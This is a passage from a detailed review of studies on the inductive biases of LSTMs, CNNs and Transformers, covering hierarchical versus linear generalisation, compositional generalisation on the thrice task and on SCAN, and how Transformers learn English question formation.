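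### What the LSTMs did instead

The LSTMs' FPA was zero for every rule, so Wilson and Frank also measured the proportion of agreement, the share of test strings on which a single network gives a particular rule's answer. On strings where the least-frequent-symbol rule and the hierarchical rule give different answers, the LSTMs returned the rarest symbol in a moderate share of cases. Wilson and Frank had expected a larger share because Weiss and colleagues had found that LSTMs can count.

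On strings where the hierarchical and linear rules give different answers, the LSTMs mostly gave the hierarchical one. The median share of hierarchical answers was 0.875 without attention and 0.75 with it. This agrees with the 2020 description lengths.

It is also better evidence than those description lengths, because the new strings control for frequency. The odd symbol is in the middle in half of the strings that separate the hierarchical and linear rules, and in fifth place in the other half. A network that always returned the rarest symbol would give the hierarchical answer half the time, and so would one that always returned the most common symbol. In the 2020 test, a network that always returned the rarest symbol would have given the hierarchical answer every time. The LSTMs' medians are well above one half, which suggests that the middle position influenced their answers, but no run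 got every string right.

### Attempts to make the networks prefer the middle

Large pre-trained Transformers do well on tests of grammatical structure, so Wilson and Frank asked whether richer training data would bring out a hierarchical preference. They began by varying the length of the strings. A recursive grammar built each string by wrapping matching pairs of symbols around a centre, which allows strings such as aabbbaa. The training set had 40 strings of three, five, seven, nine and eleven symbols, with each length equally common. In half of the strings all the symbols were the same, and in the rest the middle symbol was also the rarest. No fixed position gives the right answer at every length, so the linear rule no longer fits the training data.

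The test used strings whose middle symbol is the more common one. For abbba, the hierarchical rule gives b and the least-frequent-symbol rule gives a. The grammar can produce 60 such strings, and all 100 runs of the Transformer returned the rarest symbol for every one.

In the first re-test, the odd symbol always occurred exactly once, so a network could have passed by detecting a symbol that occurred once. That shortcut fails on the 60 mirrored strings, where the rarer symbol is never in the middle and so always occurs an even number of times. To get this result, the Transformers had to be sensitive to which symbol was less frequent. The CNNs and LSTMs also favored the rarest symbol, but none of their runs followed either rule perfectly.

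The next training set also had 40 strings, but short ones were more common. At each step, the grammar had an even chance of adding another pair of symbols or stopping, so about half of the mixed strings had three symbols, a quarter had five, and so on. Recursive processes with a constant chance of stopping produce this pattern, called a geometric distribution, and Wilson and Frank thought it might give the networks a cue that the strings were nested.

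Changing how often each length occurred reversed the preference of the CNNs and LSTMs. They now returned the middle symbol more often than the rarest, and the change was clearer in the LSTMs. The Transformer still followed the least-frequent-symbol rule perfectly in 95% of runs. But since there were only two possible answers, any answer other than the rarest symbol counted as hierarchical, including a guess. No CNN or LSTM run gave the middle symbol every time, so the reversal is only weak evidence that these networks had learned to find the middle.

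Finally, Wilson and Frank added brackets to both sets of strings, in training and in testing, to mark the nesting. The string babab became [b[a[b]a]b]. The table gives the FPA for all five training sets, with a dash where no run followed any candidate rule perfectly.

| Training set | LSTMs | CNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four strings | – | 0.84 (fifth) | 0.79 (rarest) |
| Equal share of each length | – | – | 1.00 (rarest) |
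| Equal share of each length, brackets | – | 0.74 (middle) | 0.70 (rarest) |
| Mostly short strings | – | – | 0.95 (rarest) |
| Mostly short strings, brackets | – | 0.55 (middle) | 0.18 (rarest) |

The brackets changed the CNN's behaviour most, and more than half of its runs now returned the middle symbol every time. However, a peer reviewer noticed that brackets make the middle symbol easy to find without tracking the nesting, because it is the only symbol with an opening bracket immediately before it and a closing bracket immediately after it. Wilson and Frank suspect that the CNN used this cue. The CNN's three-token window makes this likely, since it is exactly wide enough to contain "[b]".

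The other networks could have used the same shortcut, but they did not do so consistently. The LSTMs kept the preferences they had without brackets, leaning toward the rarest symbol when all lengths were equally common and toward the middle symbol when most strings were short. McCoy and colleagues also found that brackets did not give a GRU a hierarchical preference. The Transformers still favoured the rarest symbol when scored string by string, but less consistently. On the mostly short strings, brackets reduced their share of perfect runs from 95% to 18%.

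### Which claims survive

The CNN still preferred a fixed position on the larger test set. It has this preference only when a fixed position fits the training data. In later experiments with different data, the same network leaned toward the rarest symbol or picked out the middle one.

The claim that LSTMs prefer the hierarchical rule to the linear one also still holds, in the weak form that description length had suggested. Whether LSTMs prefer the hierarchical rule to the least-frequent-symbol rule depends on the training strings.

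The claim about Transformers does not hold for the network at the centre of the 2020 study. In both studies, its runs avoided the linear rule by choosing the rarest symbol. This removes the strongest result that Kharitonov and Chaabouni offered in support of Elman's theory. It does not refute the theory, which is about brains and does not depend on any one network.

Wilson and Frank kept the original settings, so they did not re-test the networks that had seemed to favour the hierarchical rule most strongly. In the 2020 experiments, the Transformers with larger embeddings, the Transformer with dropout of 0.2 and the decoder-only variant all had an FPA of 1.00 for the hierarchical rule. The rarest symbol was always in the middle of the test strings, so these scores fit the least-frequent-symbol rule equally well. Wilson and Frank also mention that a different optimiser or longer training could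 change a network's preference. All their runs used Adam, and longer training sometimes makes a network generalise differently long after it has fitted its training data.

The larger embeddings matter most because they could plausibly change the outcome. The Transformer has to fit a symbol's identity and its position into the same vector, and it needs the position to find the middle of a string. A vector of 64 or 256 numbers has more room for position than one of 16. With larger embeddings, the Transformer might follow the hierarchical rule, or it might return the rarest symbol more consistently. Its output for abaaa would help to show which.

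## Combining known parts or repeating a stored answer

Embedding size also affects the last of the four 2020 tasks, in which a network has to apply *thrice* to new symbols. For *thrice* a₄₀, the composition rule gives b₄₀b₄₀b₄₀ and the memorisation rule gives b₄₀. Recurrent networks had failed on SCAN, the larger benchmark this task is based on, while a convolutional network had done surprisingly well.

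### SCAN and the verb "jump"

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words, each paired with a sequence of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. A person who learns a new verb can immediately understand it followed by "twice", and SCAN tests whether networks can do the same.

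Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations of recurrent networks. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best one got 99.8% of the remaining commands right. In a harder test, the training data contained every command without "jump", plus "jump" by itself. The best network got 1.2% of the longer "jump" commands right. When they withheld "turn left" in the same way, the best score was 90.3%. They suggest that "turn left" was easier because its action, LTURN, also occurs in the outputs of other commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP occurs only with "jump".

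The network's internal vectors fit this account. The encoder's vector for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", with cosine similarities of 0.73 and 0.65. The nearest training command to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15, so the network had not learned that "jump" was the same kind of word. Training on examples of "jump" in longer commands raised accuracy on the remaining commands of that kind, to 38.3% with eight examples and 88.4% with 32.

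In *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019), Dessì and Baroni gave the same test to a convolutional network (CNN), which averaged 69.2%. They also used a test from *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) in which "around" and "right" both occur in training but never together. The CNN scored 56.7% on it, compared with 2.5% for an LSTM. Each CNN score comes from the best of about 2,500 settings for that test. The best single setting for both tests scored 60.7% and 53.3%. That network had six layers and about four times as many parameters as the best LSTM, so architecture was not the only difference between them.

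The CNN's errors were spread evenly rather than clustered around particular words. This counted against Dessì and Baroni's first suspicion, that the network had learned some rules, such as the one for "twice", and missed others. The network carried out "jump left after walk" correctly but left out the jump in "jump left after run". It could therefore get most commands right without learning a rule that applied to every verb.

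### Six, twenty-four or thirty-six examples of tripling

As Kharitonov and Chaabouni raised M, the number of tripling examples, from 6 to 24 to 36, the number of test strings fell from 34 to 16 to 4. With fewer test strings, the total description length falls even if the network's behaviour stays the same, so the table divides each total by the number of test strings. For comparison, guessing evenly among all tokens takes 14.9 nats for a composed answer and 7.4 for a memorised one.

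| Network | M | FPA, compose | FPA, memorise | Nats per answer, compose | Nats per answer, memorise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no attention | 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 19.3 | 4.6 |
| LSTM, no attention | 24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 14.9 | 5.6 |
| LSTM, no attention | 36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.7 | 9.6 |
| LSTM, attention | 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 19.4 | 4.8 |
| LSTM, attention | 24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 16.5 | 9.9 |
| LSTM, attention | 36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 15.6 | 17.7 |
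| CNN | 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| CNN | 24 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| CNN | 36 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.4 | 12.5 |
| Transformer | 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 36.3 | 1.6 |
| Transformer | 24 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 36.6 | 1.7 |
| Transformer | 36 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 37.0 | 1.6 |

The CNN leaned toward memorisation after six examples and toward composition after 24. With 36 examples, it composed perfectly in 75% of runs.

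The Transformer was biased toward memorisation throughout, and its nats per answer hardly changed. Its FPA for memorisation rose from 0.00 to 0.82, but the shrinking test set can account for most of the rise. If each run had the same independent chance of memorising each string, an FPA of 0.35 on sixteen strings would correspond to 0.77 on four.

The paper's appendices give a memorisation FPA of 0.00 instead of 0.82 for the same setting, with exactly the same description lengths. The higher figure is more plausible, because Transformers with 128 and 1,024 hidden units had nearly the same description lengths as the standard one, and their FPAs were 0.66 and 0.60.

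With 36 examples, the LSTM with attention had a significantly shorter description length for composition than for memorisation. But encoding the composed answers with it took slightly more nats than guessing would, so it was mostly giving other answers. For the LSTM without attention, the two description lengths did not differ significantly.

### The effect of embedding size

All these networks represented each symbol as a vector of 16 numbers. The next table shows the results of using larger vectors with 36 examples.

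| Network | Embedding size | FPA, compose | Nats per answer, compose | Nats per answer, memorise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no attention | 16 | 0.00 | 10.7 | 9.6 |
| LSTM, no attention | 64 | 0.95 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| LSTM, no attention | 256 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| LSTM, attention | 16 | 0.00 | 15.6 | 17.7 |
| LSTM, attention | 64 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 11.9 |
| LSTM, attention | 256 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 12.3 |
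| CNN | 16 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 12.5 |
| CNN | 64 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| CNN | 256 | 0.95 | 0.0 | 34.9 |
| Transformer | 16 | 0.00 | 37.0 | 1.6 |
| Transformer | 64 | 0.00 | 25.8 | 17.3 |
| Transformer | 256 | 0.10 | 17.7 | 26.9 |
| Decoder-only variant | 64 | 0.10 | 24.1 | 14.5 |

With embeddings of size 64, both LSTMs composed perfectly in 95% of runs, up from none. They did nearly as well as the CNN, which appears to be the only network that learns to compose in the main results. This is one of the largest effects of any setting in the study. Kharitonov and Chaabouni counted three reversed preferences in 136 settings, but this change is apparently not among them, because the LSTM without attention had no significant preference to reverse and the one with attention already leaned toward composition.

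The Transformer's preference reversed at size 256, where the composition rule had the significantly shorter description, but only 10% of runs composed perfectly, and guessing would have needed fewer nats for either rule. At size 64, the Transformer and the decoder-only variant favoured memorisation, but both did worse than guessing on both rules. These networks had mostly stopped memorising without learning to compose.

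Crowding could explain part of the effect, because the model has to distinguish 40 symbols using vectors of 16 numbers, and dropout sets about half of those numbers to zero at each training step. Consistent with this, reducing the dropout probability from 0.5 to 0.2 raised the LSTMs' FPA for composition to 0.30 without attention and 0.45 with it, even with the small vectors. But with no dropout at all, both LSTMs significantly preferred memorisation, so dropout must have another effect.

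### A thousand symbols, and SCAN itself

Kharitonov and Chaabouni also ran the task with 1,000 symbols. They started with ten examples of tripling and added ten at a time, retraining from scratch at each stage and measuring the nats per remaining answer under the composition rule. The researchers used 64-dimensional embeddings in all networks and gave the Transformer a second layer, because networks with the original settings could not reliably learn so many symbols.

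The CNN needed almost no nats per answer after twenty examples, which covered only 2% of the symbols. The LSTM without attention started further from composition than the Transformer, overtook it after about 120 examples, and needed close to zero nats after 600. The Transformer improved only slightly over the whole range, and its runs varied widely. The experiment did not measure the memorisation rule, so a high number of nats shows only that a network was not composing.

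Another appendix reports the method's results on SCAN's "jump" test. The memorisation rule answered every command that contained "jump" with a single JUMP. CNNs with windows of three, five and eight words matched the composition rule on 14%, 26% and 36% of the commands. LSTMs and Transformers matched either rule on less than 1%. Yet every network had a much shorter description length for composition than for memorisation. The Transformer's was 7,300 nats for composition and 23,700 for memorisation, and the LSTM without attention had 8,300 and 45,000.

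Kharitonov and Chaabouni conclude that a preference for memorising does not explain why networks fail on SCAN, but this holds only for an extreme form of memorisation. For "walk twice and jump", their memorisation rule outputs only JUMP and omits the walking, which the network has learned to carry out from thousands of other commands. A network that walks twice and then gets "jump" wrong would be closer to the composition rule, even if it had learned nothing about combining "jump" with other words. So the networks might still have treated "jump" itself as a stored exception without this comparison detecting it.

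### A fixed test set and twenty-two kinds of answer

Wilson and Frank kept the test set from shrinking as M grew by raising the number of symbols to 100, setting M to 6, 24 or 36, and always testing the same 51 symbols (numbers 50 to 100). None of these 51 symbols occurred with *thrice* in training.

They also sorted the answers into more categories. In their notation, A is the output that belongs to the input symbol, and B, C and D are any other outputs. There are 22 templates: two with one symbol, five with two and fifteen with three. The table shows four of them.

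| Template | Possible output for *thrice* a₇₀ | What the network got right |
|---|---|---|
| A A A | b₇₀ b₇₀ b₇₀ | everything |
| A | b₇₀ | the symbol (this is the memorisation rule) |
| A B B | b₇₀ b₃ b₃ | the first symbol and the length |
| B B B | b₃ b₃ b₃ | the length and the repetition |

Each architecture had 100 runs at each value of M. No LSTM or Transformer run matched a single template on every test string, and only three of the 300 CNN runs did. Two of these matched B B B after training on six examples, and one matched A A A after training on 24.

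Each network still favored particular output strings. The CNN's most common answer after 36 examples was A A A. LSTMs mostly answered B B B after six examples and gave A B B more often as M rose, until the two were about equally common in the LSTM with attention. After six examples, the Transformer's most common answers were A and B, and 21% of its answers reached the maximum length of 200 symbols. With more examples, B B B replaced B as one of its most common answers.

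When only A and A A A are compared, these results broadly agree with those from 2020. The LSTMs and the Transformer gave A more often than A A A, while the CNN came to prefer A A A. But the LSTMs most often gave answers that neither of the two original rules predicts.

The near absence of perfect runs is less informative than it seems. If a CNN run gets each string right with the same independent probability, the 2020 FPA of 0.75 on four strings corresponds to 93% accuracy per string. A run that accurate would get all 51 strings right less than 3% of the time. Wilson and Frank's design made the test equally hard at every M, but much harder overall. The larger symbol set also weakened the evidence for tripling, since 36 examples now covered 36% of the symbols instead of 90%. The networks apparently still used 16-number embeddings, now for 100 symbols, so the LSTMs may have given few A A A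 answers because of the size of their embeddings, as seems to have happened in 2020.

### Whether A B B counts as composition

Wilson and Frank classify A B B as compositional. They define a compositional process as one whose output depends on the individual input symbols and on how they combine, and they argue that *thrice* could mean something other than tripling. It might mean "write the symbol's output, then two copies of another symbol". Under this reading, a₇₀ determines the first output symbol and *thrice* determines the length, so both parts of the input contribute. B B B fails the test because nothing in the output corresponds to a₇₀. (One sentence in their paper calls A B B compositional because its output lacks the input's symbol, but this contradicts their own definition and is probably a slip.)

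The main difficulty for this view is that every training example with *thrice* has the form A A A, so a network that applied A B B to all symbols would get those examples wrong. A B B can therefore describe a network's behaviour only on new symbols, with a different rule for familiar ones. A learner that treats the two groups differently has not learned one meaning for *thrice*. The networks also did not tend to reuse the same B from one answer to the next, so *thrice* did not contribute a fixed pair of symbols either.

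In answers of more than one symbol, at least 97.6% of the non-A symbols, on average, had occurred with *thrice* in training, which suggests a simpler explanation. During training, any of the 100 output symbols could appear in first place, but only the M tripled ones appeared in second or third place. A network that learned which symbols are possible in each place would tend to write b₇₀ first and then continue with symbols it had seen in those places. Neither team tested this explanation. If it is right, the network has not learned to triple, but A B B shows that it handles the symbol and the length partly separately, which is some progress over repeating a stored answer.

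### Word pairs that never occurred in training

Wilson and Frank then returned to SCAN to test whether richer data would help. Their first training set contained "jump" only by itself, as before, and only the CNNs generalised, though poorly. The second set also included "jump" in longer commands, except those in which "twice" or "thrice" applied to it. All four architectures then got most of the withheld commands right.

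The remaining errors were concentrated in commands that look easier. The networks did worse when "jump" stood directly before "twice" or "thrice" than when other words came between them, as in "jump opposite right twice". The pairs "jump twice" and "jump thrice" never occurred in training, but every other pair of neighbouring words that SCAN allows did. Wilson and Frank suspect that the networks had learned to treat an unseen pair as impossible. They did not test this by removing other pairs, but it would also fit the 2017 result for "turn left". In that test, "left twice" appeared in training commands such as "walk left twice", so the withheld commands contained no new pairs. Every test string in the *thrice* task, by contrast, is a new pair.

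### Results since 2022

A network can pass the "jump" test if it is trained on more verbs, even when "jump" still appears only by itself in training. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) added made-up verbs that behaved like "walk", without enlarging the training set. With enough of these verbs, LSTMs and Transformers scored nearly perfectly, and the vector for "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs.

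Each added verb had to occur in several longer commands. The networks did poorly when most occurred in only one. This could help explain why the Transformer barely improved on the 1,000-symbol task, where each symbol can occur in only one longer input.

In another experiment, Patel and colleagues first trained a Transformer with 50 verbs and then trained it further on the original SCAN data. It scored nearly perfectly on "jump" when they updated only the embeddings and output layer, but did very poorly when they updated all the weights. In the second case, further training on the original data moved the network away from weights that could already combine verbs with other words.

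Larger Transformers did worse in the experiments by Patel and colleagues, whereas larger embeddings had helped in the *thrice* task. The two findings may be compatible, because Patel and colleagues enlarged the embeddings and the inner layers together.

Without such changes to the data, small Transformers still fail. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), two-layer Transformers got every "jump" command wrong under every weight-decay schedule tested (weight decay is a penalty that keeps weights small). *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) reports 47.8% accuracy on "jump" and 20.4% on "around right" for a Transformer also given phrase templates with open slots. In *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), a specialised system called MIRAGE reached 99.6% on SCAN after training on randomly generated grammars instead of SCAN's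 own examples.

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, measured the effect of added verbs in the most detail. They trained Transformers on 120 variants of SCAN, with 14 seeds each and training sets of roughly equal size. Average accuracy on "jump" rose from at most about 3% with no added verbs to 93% with 90 added verbs. Results for new sentence structures were similar. When the training set contained a single example with "opposite", the networks learned to use the word in longer commands only if they had also seen many other ways of combining a verb with a direction.

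Adding one kind of variety to the training set did not always help the model handle another kind. When the set included 90 added verbs, also adding 90 ways of combining verbs and directions lowered accuracy on "jump" from 93% to 76%. Moisio and colleagues attribute the drop to the fixed size of the training set, which left fewer examples of each item.

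## Transformers and English questions, 2021 to 2025

The hierarchical task gave each network four short strings without words or phrases. Between 2021 and 2025, four teams instead trained Transformers on about 100,000 English examples from McCoy and colleagues' question task or a close variant. The hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary to the front of the question. Transformers did this on 0.03% to 99% of the withheld questions, depending on the study and the network.

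### Transformers trained from scratch

Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, trained seq2seq Transformers with three layers, four attention heads and vectors of 128 numbers. For comparison, they trained single-layer LSTMs and GRUs with 256 units. They trained each design with ten random seeds for up to 100 passes through the data, ending a run early once accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence stopped improving.

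On average, every design got at least 95% of new sentences of the familiar kinds exactly right. On the withheld questions, the Transformers' median first-word accuracy was 0.03%, with almost no variation between seeds. They moved the first auxiliary to the front nearly every time, and changing the learning rate made no difference. The recurrent networks varied more, and GRUs with one kind of attention had a median of 32.9%.

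Petty and Frank used three other tasks. On verb tense, the Transformers again followed the linear rule, as the recurrent networks did. The negation task was to insert "not" in the main clause. In "Because the cat will swim the bird will sing", the hierarchical rule negates *sing* and the linear rule negates *swim*, the first verb. Every design followed the linear rule.

In the last task, the network translated sentences into logical formulas. In "The boy by the king sees himself", *himself* refers to the boy under the hierarchical rule and to the king, the nearest noun before the verb, under the linear rule. Transformers and GRUs mostly produced formulas with the king. LSTMs without attention produced the boy in a median of 65.8% of cases, so here a recurrent network followed the hierarchical rule more often than the Transformer did.

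Petty and Frank conclude that large Transformers succeed on grammar tests because of their training data rather than a bias in the architecture. A year earlier, Kharitonov and Chaabouni had reported a hierarchical preference in a small Transformer, but the least-frequent-symbol rule can explain that result, so the two studies need not conflict.

### Transformers trained on natural text first

*Coloring the Blank Slate* (Mueller, Frank and colleagues, 2022) directly tested the role of training data. It used two seq2seq Transformers, T5 and BART, and their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART. All four have 12 layers and had learned, in pretraining, to restore masked parts of large amounts of text. Mueller and colleagues then trained them for ten passes on 100,000 examples of each task, about half of which were sentences to copy.

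The tasks were forming questions and turning active sentences into passive ones, in English and German. In the passive task, the hierarchical rule moves the object to the front, while the linear rule moves the second noun there. From "Her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail", the hierarchical rule gives "Her quail was annoyed by her walruses above my unicorns" and the linear rule gives "My unicorns were annoyed by her walruses".

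The table gives the percentage of withheld sentences in which each network moved the word that the hierarchical rule selects. The last four rows come from a control experiment in which the team replaced the pretrained weights with random ones and trained for up to 500 passes. Those rows give the highest score at any point in training, while the others give averages.

| Network | English questions | English passives | German questions | German passives |
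|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, from scratch | 11 | 5 | 33 | 44 |
| Transformer, from scratch | 7 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| T5 | 87 | 100 | – | – |
| mT5 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| BART | 96 | 100 | – | – |
| mBART | 59 | 80 | 82 | 98 |
| T5, random weights | 48 | 25 | – | – |
| mT5, random weights | 50 | 25 | 44 | 50 |
| BART, random weights | 40 | 30 | – | – |
| mBART, random weights | 48 | 29 | 38 | 44 |

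The LSTMs and Transformers trained from scratch had one layer, and they followed the linear rule where they did not follow the hierarchical one. The large networks with random weights followed neither rule consistently. Their best scores on English questions were at most one half, the score expected from guessing between a sentence's two auxiliaries. Size and depth alone therefore do not explain the pretrained networks' results.

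Pretraining might have included direct evidence for the hierarchical rule. To check, Mueller and colleagues searched 118 million English sentences from mT5's training text for statements next to their matching questions, where both sentences had at least two auxiliaries. They found 13 such pairs, all of which also fit the linear rule. From the frequency of these pairs and of relative clauses in subjects, they estimated that the almost four billion English sentences mT5 was trained on included about two pairs that could distinguish the rules.

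However, the search covered only pairs of statements and questions. A question such as "Has the man who hasn't eaten left?" is evidence for the hierarchical rule even without the matching statement, because it shows where the auxiliaries belong. Mueller and colleagues accept that the pretraining data probably contained such structures, so the pretrained networks might just produce whichever question more closely resembles that data.

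They think this unlikely, partly because of an experiment in which they trained mT5 on English passives and on copying German sentences, then asked it for German passives. The model moved the correct noun to the front but used English word order and the wrong grammatical case. This suggests that it had learned a series of steps for English and applied them to German. A network that only matched its output to familiar German sentences would not have written such ungrammatical ones.

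### Hierarchical answers after long training

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, obtained hierarchical behaviour without pretraining. They trained decoder-only language models on McCoy and colleagues' question and tense data, with 100,000 examples for each task. The statement, a task marker and the question formed one sequence, and the models learned to predict each token from those before it. The models had 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 layers, with ten seeds at each depth. Training ran for 300,000 updates on batches of eight examples, or 24 passes through the data.

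At the best depth for each task, accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences levelled off early, while accuracy on the withheld kinds kept rising. If the team had stopped training when accuracy on the familiar kinds peaked, average accuracy on the withheld kinds would have been below 40% for questions and below 50% for tense. By the end of training, those averages were close to 90% and 80%, and some runs were nearly perfect. Researchers call such a delay grokking, a name from earlier experiments on small algorithmic tasks.

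The change did not show up in the training loss. On the question task, the loss was flat from about 10,000 updates, before the networks had completed one pass through the data. The loss measures only how well a network predicts the training examples, and both rules fit those equally well.

Network depth also affected generalization. Murty and colleagues counted the seeds whose accuracy on the withheld sentences ever exceeded 80%. Most did so at intermediate depths, and few or none did in the shallowest and deepest networks. All depths reached a similar training loss, so poor fitting did not cause the failures.

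The team looked for an internal property that would predict which depth worked best. The size of the weights and the concentration of attention on a few positions both increased during training at every depth, so neither predicted this. Scores on a measure of tree structure, however, were highest at the depths that generalised best. The measure compares the vector a network gives a phrase inside a sentence with the vector it gives the same phrase alone. If the two are close for all the phrases in some tree, the network's computation resembles building the sentence from those phrases.

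The trees that best described the networks' computations became similar to the correct parses at every depth, even in networks that kept moving the wrong auxiliary to the front of the question. So a Transformer's internal vectors can reflect how words are grouped even when its output doesn't follow the hierarchical rule.

### Which tokens the network learns to predict

Murty and colleagues attributed the earlier negative results to early stopping and unsuitable depths. But they had also changed the training objective, the quantity that training minimises. The earlier Transformers were seq2seq models, trained to predict only the output. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) compared five objectives in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*.

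Take the statement "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait", followed by a full stop, a marker that asks for a question, and the question itself. This makes 21 tokens, s₁ to s₂₁, and the question starts at s₁₂. Language modelling minimises

−Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

over the whole sequence. Seq2seq training keeps only the terms from i = 12 to 21. The table describes all five objectives for the question task.

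| Objective | Network and input | What the network learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | decoder only; statement and question in one sequence | every token |
| Prefix language modelling | decoder only; the same sequence | the question |
| Seq2seq | encoder for the statement, decoder for the question | the question |
| Classification | the statement | which of four auxiliaries comes first |
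| Cloze completion | statement and question, with blanks wherever the question could have an auxiliary | the blanks |

The five tasks were English questions, German questions, English passives, English verb tense, and a new task, simple agreement. In simple agreement, the network trains on single present-tense sentences, such as "my zebra by the yak swims". It is then tested on whether it gives the correct form of the main verb a higher probability than the incorrect form after "my zebra by the yaks". Simple agreement has no separate input and output, so seq2seq training does not suit it. The team did not use cloze completion for passives.

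The networks had eight attention heads per layer and vectors of 512 numbers. Most had six layers, but those for tense had four. The seq2seq networks had six layers in the encoder and six in the decoder. Training again ran for 300,000 updates of eight examples each (200,000 for simple agreement, which had half as much data), with five seeds for each combination.

Nearly all the models learned the kinds of sentence they were trained on almost perfectly. Only language modelling gave high accuracy on the withheld sentences in all five tasks. It averaged about 76% on English questions and on tense, and close to 100% on the other three. Seq2seq training did well only on tense, and prefix language modelling only on passives.

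The seq2seq networks were trained for as long as the language models, so shorter training cannot explain their failure on questions. A poor choice of depth does not explain it either. Ahuja and colleagues varied the depth from 2 to 16 layers, the number of attention heads from 2 to 32 and the vector size from 64 to 1,024, and none of the other objectives matched language modelling on English questions.

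Seq2seq training differs from language modelling in both objective and architecture, because it adds an encoder. Prefix language modelling is a cleaner comparison. In the main experiments it used the same kind of network as language modelling, in which each position attends only to earlier ones, and the only difference was that it was not trained to predict the statement. It did much worse than language modelling on English questions at six layers. At 12 layers it averaged 60%, with three of five seeds perfect, and at some depths it matched language modelling on German questions and passives. Learning to predict the statement therefore helps but is not always necessary. When every position in the statement could attend to every other, prefix language modelling failed on all three tasks.

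Ahuja and colleagues' 2024 preprint, a longer version of the paper, reports a similar contrast for two-layer GRUs, which learned the hierarchical rule for questions when trained as language models but not as seq2seq models. On this task, changing the training objective changed which rule both architectures learned.

### A shortcut in the tense task and a clue in the question task

The seq2seq networks that did well on tense may not have learned the hierarchical rule. In McCoy and colleagues' tense data, the first noun is always the subject of the main verb, so a network can get every main verb right by making it agree with the first noun. As with the least-frequent-symbol rule, the test contains no sentences for which this rule and the hierarchical one give different answers.

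Ahuja and colleagues found signs that the seq2seq networks had taken this shortcut. The tree-structure scores of these networks stayed low throughout training, while those of the language models rose. A linear classifier could recover a word's grammatical category from the language model's final vectors 99% of the time, compared with 50% for the seq2seq model. Neither measurement identifies the rule directly. For simple agreement, the team used a stricter test that scored every verb in the sentence. A network that always made verbs agree with the first noun would get all the verbs right in 33% of sentences, and the language models did much better.

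The preprint also tests the role of the copying examples. In the question data, sentences with a relative clause in the subject appear only in these examples. Removing all the copying examples greatly reduced the language models' accuracy on questions. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that without them, questions about such subjects are too unfamiliar. The removal hardly changed accuracy on tense, and *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) likewise finds that the copying examples are unnecessary for tense.

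Agreement could be another reason. To predict *do* in "the walruses that the newt does confuse do giggle", a language model needs to connect the verb with *walruses* across the relative clause. A seq2seq model has the whole statement as input and can copy *do* without working out why it is plural. Language modelling would then use evidence about hierarchy that seq2seq training leaves unused. The past-tense sentences in the tense task do not mark agreement, which would explain why removing them mattered so little. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) likewise describes sentences with a clause embedded in the middle as inducing the hierarchical rule, and its experiments vary the share of these sentences in the training data, as did those in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. Agreement cannot be the whole explanation, because language models also generalised hierarchically on simple agreement,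 where the training sentences fit both rules.

### Two rules inside one network

When a network's answers change gradually from linear to hierarchical, one rule might be replacing the other inside it. Ahuja and colleagues tested this by pruning, which removes parts of a trained network to see what the rest can do. They attached an adjustable gate to each of the 48 attention heads of a six-layer language model, froze all the weights, and trained only the gates, with a penalty for each one left open. By the end of training, every gate was either fully open or fully closed, and closed gates switched off their heads.

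They trained the gates on three kinds of data and scored only the first auxiliary of each question. The table shows the results for a network after 15,000 updates. By then it handled familiar sentences perfectly but rarely followed the hierarchical rule.

| Data for choosing the heads | Accuracy on withheld questions |
|---|---|
| No pruning | 30% |
| Ambiguous training data | 23% |
| 100 of the withheld questions | 100% |
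| Training data, with a penalty for answering the 100 withheld questions correctly | 0% |

One set of heads followed the hierarchical rule, and another followed the linear rule while still getting the familiar sentences right. The team pruned the network at regular intervals during training and found a linear subnetwork from about 6,000 updates and a hierarchical one from about 9,000, when the full network was still 5% accurate on the withheld questions. Both subnetworks remained until the end of training, even as the full network came to follow the hierarchical rule.

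There are 2⁴⁸ ways to choose a subset of 48 heads, so the search itself could have created a rule that the network did not contain. Pruning untrained networks produced only chance accuracy, 25%, which rules out the simplest version of this objection. In a stronger check, Ahuja and colleagues added to the training data 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule. They could then no longer find a linear subnetwork in the trained networks, despite trying 128 combinations of pruning settings. When they instead added examples that fit only the linear rule, they could not find a hierarchical subnetwork. The two subnetworks therefore seem to coexist because the data are ambiguous.

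Pruning removes only attention heads, so the subnetworks share the rest of each layer. They also don't explain every case. With one head per layer, the search found neither subnetwork, yet the full network averaged about 70% on the withheld questions, more than the 60% it averaged with four heads per layer.

### Comparing grammars by Bayes' rule

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that language modelling favours the hierarchical rule because that rule makes the whole text simpler to describe. Moving the first auxiliary is a simple rule for predicting one word, but a language model has to predict every word. A grammar built from phrases may do that more simply than separate linear rules would.

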